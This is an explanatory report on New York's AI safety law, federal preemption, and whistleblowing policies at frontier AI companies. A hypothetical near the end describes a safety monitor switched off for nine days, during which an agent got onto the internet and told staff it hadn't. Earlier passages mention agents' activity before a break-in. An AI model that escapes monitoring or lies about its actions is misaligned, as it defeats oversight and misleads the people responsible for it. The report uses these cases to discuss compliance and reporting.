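### Plans for more power

Hochul wants to go further, and said at the September press conference that the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch". In July, two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, had proposed a federal version, which would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or completely shut down their systems. On November 24, as she signed a five-year moratorium on selling toys with AI chatbots, Hochul said that AI regulation would be a key topic in her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will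 be a key topic in State of the State*).

The most ambitious proposal is a second RAISE Act. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the proposal would give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, and possibly limit the computing power AI companies use.

Critics of state regulation could fairly say that they predicted this. Lawmakers agreed to drop audits from the first act in 2025, and a proposal to restore them appeared before that act had taken effect. A limit on computing power would also let the state decide how large a model companies may build, whereas the present law mostly requires them to explain their practices and keep their commitments.

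DIGIT probably can't cap computing power by itself. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) gives it power to make rules that carry out the act and add reporting or publication duties. New York's courts have also been strict with agencies that make major policy without the Legislature. In 2014 the state's highest court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks because the city's Board of Health had exceeded its authority. The Legislature would almost certainly have to vote on a cap.

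Hochul argues that the state should expand its oversight because nobody else is doing the job. She called the Trump administration's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions" and complained that Republican leaders in Congress had left town early. Her argument has some force after the summer's break-ins, particularly since AI executives were asking for rules. But it is a stronger argument for having a regulator than for giving one any particular power, and a federal law could fill the gap she describes.

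### The executive order

President Trump has called worst-case scenarios about AI a "hoax" and warned that too much regulation would help China. In December 2025 he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which calls for "minimally burdensome" national rules. In the order, he announced an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with this policy, told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considers onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them.

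The order can't ban states from enforcing their AI laws, although StateScoop describes it as doing so. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but a president can't create such a law by signing an order. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the order does not override state law and that a challenge would require action by a federal agency or a court. In March 2026, the article advised companies to assume that New York's and California's requirements remained fully operative.

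The task force could ask a judge to block the RAISE Act, arguing that it interferes with commerce between states. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the cost fell on farmers in other states. The RAISE Act treats in-state and out-of-state developers alike, and it applies only to models with some connection to New York.

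A free speech challenge could be a more serious problem for the state. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated hate speech and misinformation. The court found that the law probably forced companies to speak on controversial subjects. A developer might make the same argument about having to publish its views on catastrophic risk. The state would answer that a safety framework describes a company's own product and procedures, which governments have long required businesses to disclose.

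If a judge struck down one duty, the others could survive, because A. 9449 has a clause that preserves the rest of the act. For example, the state might lose the requirement to publish frameworks but keep the one to file confidential incident reports. None of the November reports on the ASSET Unit mentions a federal lawsuit against the RAISE Act, and New York was still preparing to enforce the act from January 1.

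### The voluntary agreement

In late September 2026, AI companies also made a voluntary agreement with the federal government. Such an agreement can't cancel a state statute. It might give James grounds for a case, because a company that falsely told customers it was keeping its promises under the agreement could be liable for deception.

The RAISE Act lets companies follow some federal incident-reporting rules instead of New York's. DIGIT may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then follow the federal standard if it tells DIGIT it intends to and sends DIGIT a copy of each report. A developer that does so would violate New York law if it broke the federal standard. A voluntary agreement probably wouldn't qualify unless a federal agency turned it into formal guidance with real reporting standards.

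This provision partly answers the White House, which told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. Center for Data Innovation's *New York’s AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) similarly argued in January that the act added friction and pulled the country further from a national approach. The March rewrite has since brought New York much closer to California. But the substitution covers only incident reports, so companies would still have to follow each state's rules on frameworks and registration.

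### Congress

Congress could override New York's law, but it hasn't recently come close to doing so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing many state AI laws from a budget bill. James had joined a bipartisan coalition that opposed federal legislation restricting the states.

The main proposal in 2026 is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates advanced models. In June, a coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress to reject the draft because it would override state AI laws. It was still a discussion draft in mid-November, and its supporters planned to collect comments, introduce it formally and split it into bills for separate committees. The proposal is therefore very unlikely to become law before the RAISE Act takes effect.

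A later federal law might resemble New York's, since CSIS notes that a possible federal bill is drawing on the core elements of the state acts. If it did, the public might lose little, but James could lose her role unless Congress let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, as it does for children's online privacy.

### Which powers James would keep

The executive order and the voluntary agreement don't by themselves reduce James's powers. If Congress overrode state laws on AI development, DIGIT could lose its registrations and reports, and James would probably lose the power to seek penalties under the RAISE Act, though her older powers don't depend on that act.

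Deception claims would be the safest. In 2008 the Supreme Court let smokers sue under Maine's consumer law over cigarettes sold as "light", although Congress had barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds. The Court reasoned that a general duty not to deceive was not a rule about smoking and health, and James could argue that it is not a rule about AI either. She could still subpoena records to investigate such deception. The SHIELD Act would probably survive too, because it applies to any business that holds New Yorkers' private data.

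A claim that reckless testing is an unfair practice would be much more vulnerable, because a judge would have to say how a developer ought to test its models, which a federal law might forbid states to do. James's powers over chatbots for children look safer, since Trump's order said the legislation his administration recommended should not override state child-safety laws.

The portal does not depend on an AI statute, so James could keep accepting complaints. Section 740 is a general employment law, and a federal act on AI development would be unlikely to displace it. A worker who reported a breach of the RAISE Act shortly before a court struck it down should also keep her protection, as long as she reasonably believed at the time that the act had been breached.

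## What AI companies need to change

The alert doesn't require AI companies to do anything, but it tells their staff where to complain. A company that handles an internal warning badly is therefore more likely to be contacted about it by a state lawyer. Some of the changes companies should make were already required by law before the alert or will be from January 2027, while others are only prudent. Which changes are legally required depends on the kind of company.

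| | Large frontier developer | Smaller frontier developer | Business that only uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post the Section 740 notice and don't retaliate (staff in New York) | Required | Required | Required |
| Keep records that a foreseeable lawsuit would need | Required | Required | Required |
| Report critical safety incidents | Required | Required, but with no specific penalty in New York | Not required |
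| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Run an anonymous internal channel | Required for covered employees in California, and in Illinois from 2027 | Prudent | Prudent |
| Train managers and review personnel decisions about reporters | Prudent | Prudent | Prudent |

Developers whose models stay below the RAISE Act's computing threshold belong in the last column, as do accredited universities doing academic research, which the act exempts, as Morrison Foerster notes. A start-up with five employees needs someone other than the founder, perhaps an outside lawyer, to take complaints about the founder, but it doesn't need a compliance department. Hospitals and banks that buy their AI should check that the supplier's contract doesn't stop hospital or bank staff from reporting faults to the authorities.

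### Contracts and the workplace notice

A company should start by collecting every agreement that could make someone afraid to talk to the government, including employment contracts, exit agreements, share plans and contracts with outside testers. It should then remove any terms that make people ask permission or give notice before talking, give up a reward, or lose shares for talking.

The law on confidentiality terms varies by state, so the simplest approach is to put the same exception in every agreement. It should say that the agreement doesn't prevent anyone from giving information to a federal, state or local authority, and that nobody has to tell the company if they do. An exception that mentions only federal agencies would leave an engineer unsure whether they could report to Attorney General James. The company should also write to former staff who signed older versions, saying that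 the exception applies to them too.

An exception for reports to the authorities may not help much if employees constantly hear that they mustn't talk. In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing frustration at Google DeepMind's London laboratory over legally binding limits on what employees could say. A company can usually restrict what its staff tell the press, but in the same training session where it explains this, it should remind them just as prominently that the restriction doesn't cover what they tell the authorities.

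Section 740 requires every employer to post a notice of workers' rights in an accessible, well-lit place that employees and job applicants use, according to the text on FindLaw. Companies can print the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*. New York also requires employers to make digital copies of these notices available, which matters for people who rarely come to the office. The state's notice reproduces the statute, including its definitions, so few engineers will read all of it. A short covering note could explain that they normally have to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, and describe the exceptions.

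### Who hears the warning

An internal reporting channel is not much use unless it reaches someone who can stop a training run or delay a release, and someone who understands the warning. OpenAI's leaders didn't grasp what one of its teams had seen in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and a compliance officer alone probably wouldn't have done better.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' agreement, and it recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. An employee at either company might take a safety concern to the right committee and find that it lacks the power to stop a release.

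Most warnings start as a conversation with a manager, and few engineers announce that they are blowing the whistle. An engineer who says "I'm not comfortable signing this" may be making a refusal that Section 740 protects. Managers need to recognise such remarks, write down what the engineer said and when, and pass it on the same day. They also need to know that Section 740 protects engineers who are reasonably mistaken, so a manager who retaliates isn't excused by being right about the underlying issue.

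Section 740 encourages workers to take their concerns to a supervisor, who is often the person who writes their performance reviews. A company can't avoid this, but it can require someone outside the team to approve any dismissal, demotion or poor review in the year after a warning, based on records that predate it. If the company had a genuine reason for its decision, this check will also preserve the proof.

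OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 illustrates why employees want such a check. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), gives more of the researchers' side. Jasmine Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left accessible to her, and reported it within minutes. Mikita Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Koch, Turner and Scorah campaign for or support whistleblowers, and OpenAI maintains that all three researchers broke its rules on sensitive information. But if Wang's account is accurate, her former colleagues have a reason to keep quiet about their own mistakes. An outside reviewer could have told them whether the company treated similar breaches the same way,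 without publishing the details.

### What the published policies promise

OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, and expanded it from three pages to thirteen in January 2026. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. Staff can use an anonymous line that lets the company write back to them.

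For ordinary misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and promises an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances. It sets no deadlines for "AI Safety Concerns", a separate category that includes breaches of its safety framework. The compliance team reviews these concerns with experts and may take them to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. It may also conclude that the right people have already made the decision. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation. Such a review is reasonable for a dispute about how much risk to accept, but a claim that somebody skipped a promised test needs an investigator. An engineer with such a claim might do better to report it as misconduct, which includes intentional breaches of the company's AI policies.

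OpenAI also tells staff that they may go to any outside authority without informing the company first. This is more generous than Section 740, and it could mislead an employee in New York. If she followed this policy and went straight to James, she might lose the statute's protection because she hadn't told a supervisor, and would then have only OpenAI's promise to rely on. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, warns that such promises generally create no enforceable rights unless a company says so explicitly. OpenAI could fix this by agreeing never to use the missing notice as a defence.

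AIWI judged OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's and found that it at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The policy still offered no way to appeal, and AIWI could not tell how independent the compliance team was. OpenAI also did not commit in the policy to the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, though it may provide them in practice.

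Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers only breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). An outside supplier, NAVEX, passes reports to the executive responsible for the framework, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern him. Warnings therefore reach a powerful executive quickly, but he judges complaints about his own area. Google DeepMind and xAI had published no full policy by June 2026, and Meta had published only its harassment policy.

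In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* scored the companies' policies out of 10. The institute repeated the exercise that November and in July 2026.

| | July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

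For comparison, the institute scored ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems, at 8.35 in July 2025. Every company except xAI has clearly improved, but the small gaps between the top three mean little. A company scores zero wherever the institute has no information, so the scores partly measure openness. Google did well largely because of its answers to a survey. At least one score looks wrong, because OpenAI got zero in 2026 for anonymous two-way communication, which its policy plainly describes.

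Every company scored zero for measuring whether its whistleblowing channel works and for watching for retaliation for a year after a case closes. OpenAI also scored zero for protecting people who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, while Anthropic and Google got full marks. About three months later, OpenAI dismissed Balesni and his colleagues.

A company with a bad culture can also score well on its written policies. The Future of Life Institute called Meta's policy scores reasonable but said the company undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

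### When a warning starts the clock

The RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to the state may run from when an engineer knew of it, so the time on an internal report could determine whether the company reported too late. A channel designed for personnel complaints is too slow to meet that deadline. If an engineer files a report at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a company that allows two business days for an acknowledgement may not answer until Tuesday evening, a day after the deadline could have passed. Large developers presumably have faster incident teams, but an engineer may not send the report to them. Whoever opens the report should ask at once whether it could describe a critical safety incident, and somebody with authority to decide should be on call at weekends. If they decide it doesn't, the company should record why.

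Companies should also check their published frameworks before January. For each promise, they should name the person responsible and the record that would prove it was kept. A promise to test every model before release, for example, requires a test result for each model, dated before its release. If that record doesn't exist, the company either broke the promise or can't prove it kept it.

An engineer's written warning about such a gap can become evidence against the company. Telling staff to put less in writing, as some lawyers will be tempted to do, would probably backfire, because they could still talk to James and the company would have no records to contradict the engineer's account.

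### Records, subpoenas and the search for a source

New York courts generally expect a company to stop deleting relevant records once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, which can be before it receives a subpoena. In 2012 a state appeals court upheld a sanction against the satellite television company EchoStar, which had let its system keep deleting emails automatically. The sanction allowed the jury to assume that the missing emails would have hurt EchoStar's case.

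After an internal warning, an AI company should copy a system before repairing it. Evidence can be in test environments as well as emails, and engineers routinely rebuild these temporary environments when something breaks. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, the agents' activity in the months before the Hugging Face attack crashed the service that hosted their message board. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the board. The group doesn't suggest that this was deliberate, but an innocent repair may look like destruction of evidence a year later.

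When a subpoena arrives, the company's lawyers should suspend automatic deletion, tell the relevant staff what to keep, and talk to the state's lawyers early about what the state needs. The company can withhold privileged documents or ask a judge to narrow the demand. It can offer employees a lawyer but shouldn't tell them to avoid investigators. An engineer should check the company's answers against the logs, since a false answer may do more damage than the original problem. Sending as little as possible is also risky, since California's complaint against OpenAI describes the redacted messages the company supplied.

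Executives shouldn't try to find out who complained, even though they will want to know. If the company identifies the person and later demotes her for any reason, it can no longer argue that the decision-makers didn't know about her complaint. It may also identify the wrong person, and colleagues who see the search will be less likely to report the next problem to anyone.

British regulators fined Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, about £640,000 for trying in 2016 to identify the author of anonymous letters about a senior hire. New York's Department of Financial Services fined the bank $15 million. The department was acting as a bank supervisor and has no such broad power over AI developers, but DIGIT is part of that department.

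Companies can still investigate a real theft of model weights or code. They should assign the investigation to people who have no say over the suspect's career, and keep the suspect's name from her managers.

### From a first warning to a state inquiry

Suppose a large frontier developer has promised in its framework that an automated monitor will watch every long agent run. At 10 a.m. on Tuesday, April 6, 2027, an engineer in its New York office tells her manager that another team switched the monitor off for nine days to save computing power. During those nine days, an agent got onto the internet and told staff it hadn't.

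1. **Tuesday morning: is this a complaint?** The manager could tell her to raise it at the next planning meeting. Instead he writes down what she said and the time, and sends it to the incident team by noon. His note also proves that she told a supervisor, which she may need under Section 740.

2. **Tuesday afternoon: fix the system or copy it?** The incident team stops the runs, saves the logs and the test environment, and only then turns the monitor back on.

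3. **Thursday: report to DIGIT?** The agent's lie counts as a critical safety incident only if it materially increased catastrophic risk, and nobody knows yet. If Tuesday's facts were enough for a reasonable belief, the report is due at 10 a.m. on Friday. The company files a short one on Thursday, describes what it doesn't know and plans to amend it. It could reasonably have decided not to file if it had strong evidence that the access was harmless, but it would have needed to write down its reasons that day.

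4. **The following week: what about the broken promise?** The company can't undo nine unmonitored days by editing its framework. It corrects a draft transparency report that described every run as monitored, and tells the engineer what it has done.

5. **Two weeks later: can the company dismiss her?** Her name is on a list for job cuts. A lawyer from another division asks when it went on. If a list from March already included her, the company has good evidence of an unrelated reason. Her name first appeared on April 12, and nobody can explain why, so the lawyer takes it off.

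6. **June: who talked?** The attorney general's ASSET Unit subpoenas the monitor's settings for the nine days. An executive wants to search the engineer's messages. The company's chief lawyer refuses and starts collecting the settings. The engineer may have complained, but so may a colleague, or DIGIT may simply have passed on the company's own report.

James could still seek up to $1 million because the company broke its framework. But if the manager had ignored the engineer, the company might also have missed the reporting deadline and published a false statement. Each could be a further violation, with a penalty of up to $3 million. Dismissing the engineer would have added a retaliation suit. The company would also have given her much better reasons to complain to the state.

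### Mistaken and malicious reports

If a channel accepts anonymous reports, some will come from people who misread a log, lost an argument about a release or want to hurt a rival. Each report takes time from the few people who understand the system, and a researcher who did nothing wrong may spend weeks under suspicion. Companies also worry about secrecy. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections because the laws could expose trade secrets.

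These drawbacks are real, but a company can limit them. Many claims about AI development are easy to check. For example, investigators can usually tell from the logs whether a monitor was on. They can also keep an accused person's name to themselves until they have looked into the claim. OpenAI's policy doesn't protect someone who knowingly makes a false report, and a company can punish such reports without punishing honest mistakes. Internal reports are also the least likely to expose trade secrets.

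Closing an internal reporting channel wouldn't stop the reports. AIWI notes that in 2021, about 75% of whistleblowers in successful Securities and Exchange Commission cases had reported internally first. That figure leaves out unsuccessful cases, so it doesn't measure how many bad reports companies receive. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch provided better evidence in 2020, when they found that publicly traded US companies with more internal reports went on to have fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. This may be because better-run companies attract more reports, and the data came from NAVEX, which sells internal reporting systems. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most reports are a nuisance.

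Workers have more reason than companies to be wary of internal channels. AIWI also notes that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the commission involved people who had reported internally first. This is partly because most people report internally first, and an employer can't easily punish someone it doesn't know about. Still, the group advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern. A company that wants to hear from its engineers before James does could publish how many people used its internal channel and how many of them still work there, which no major developer regularly does.
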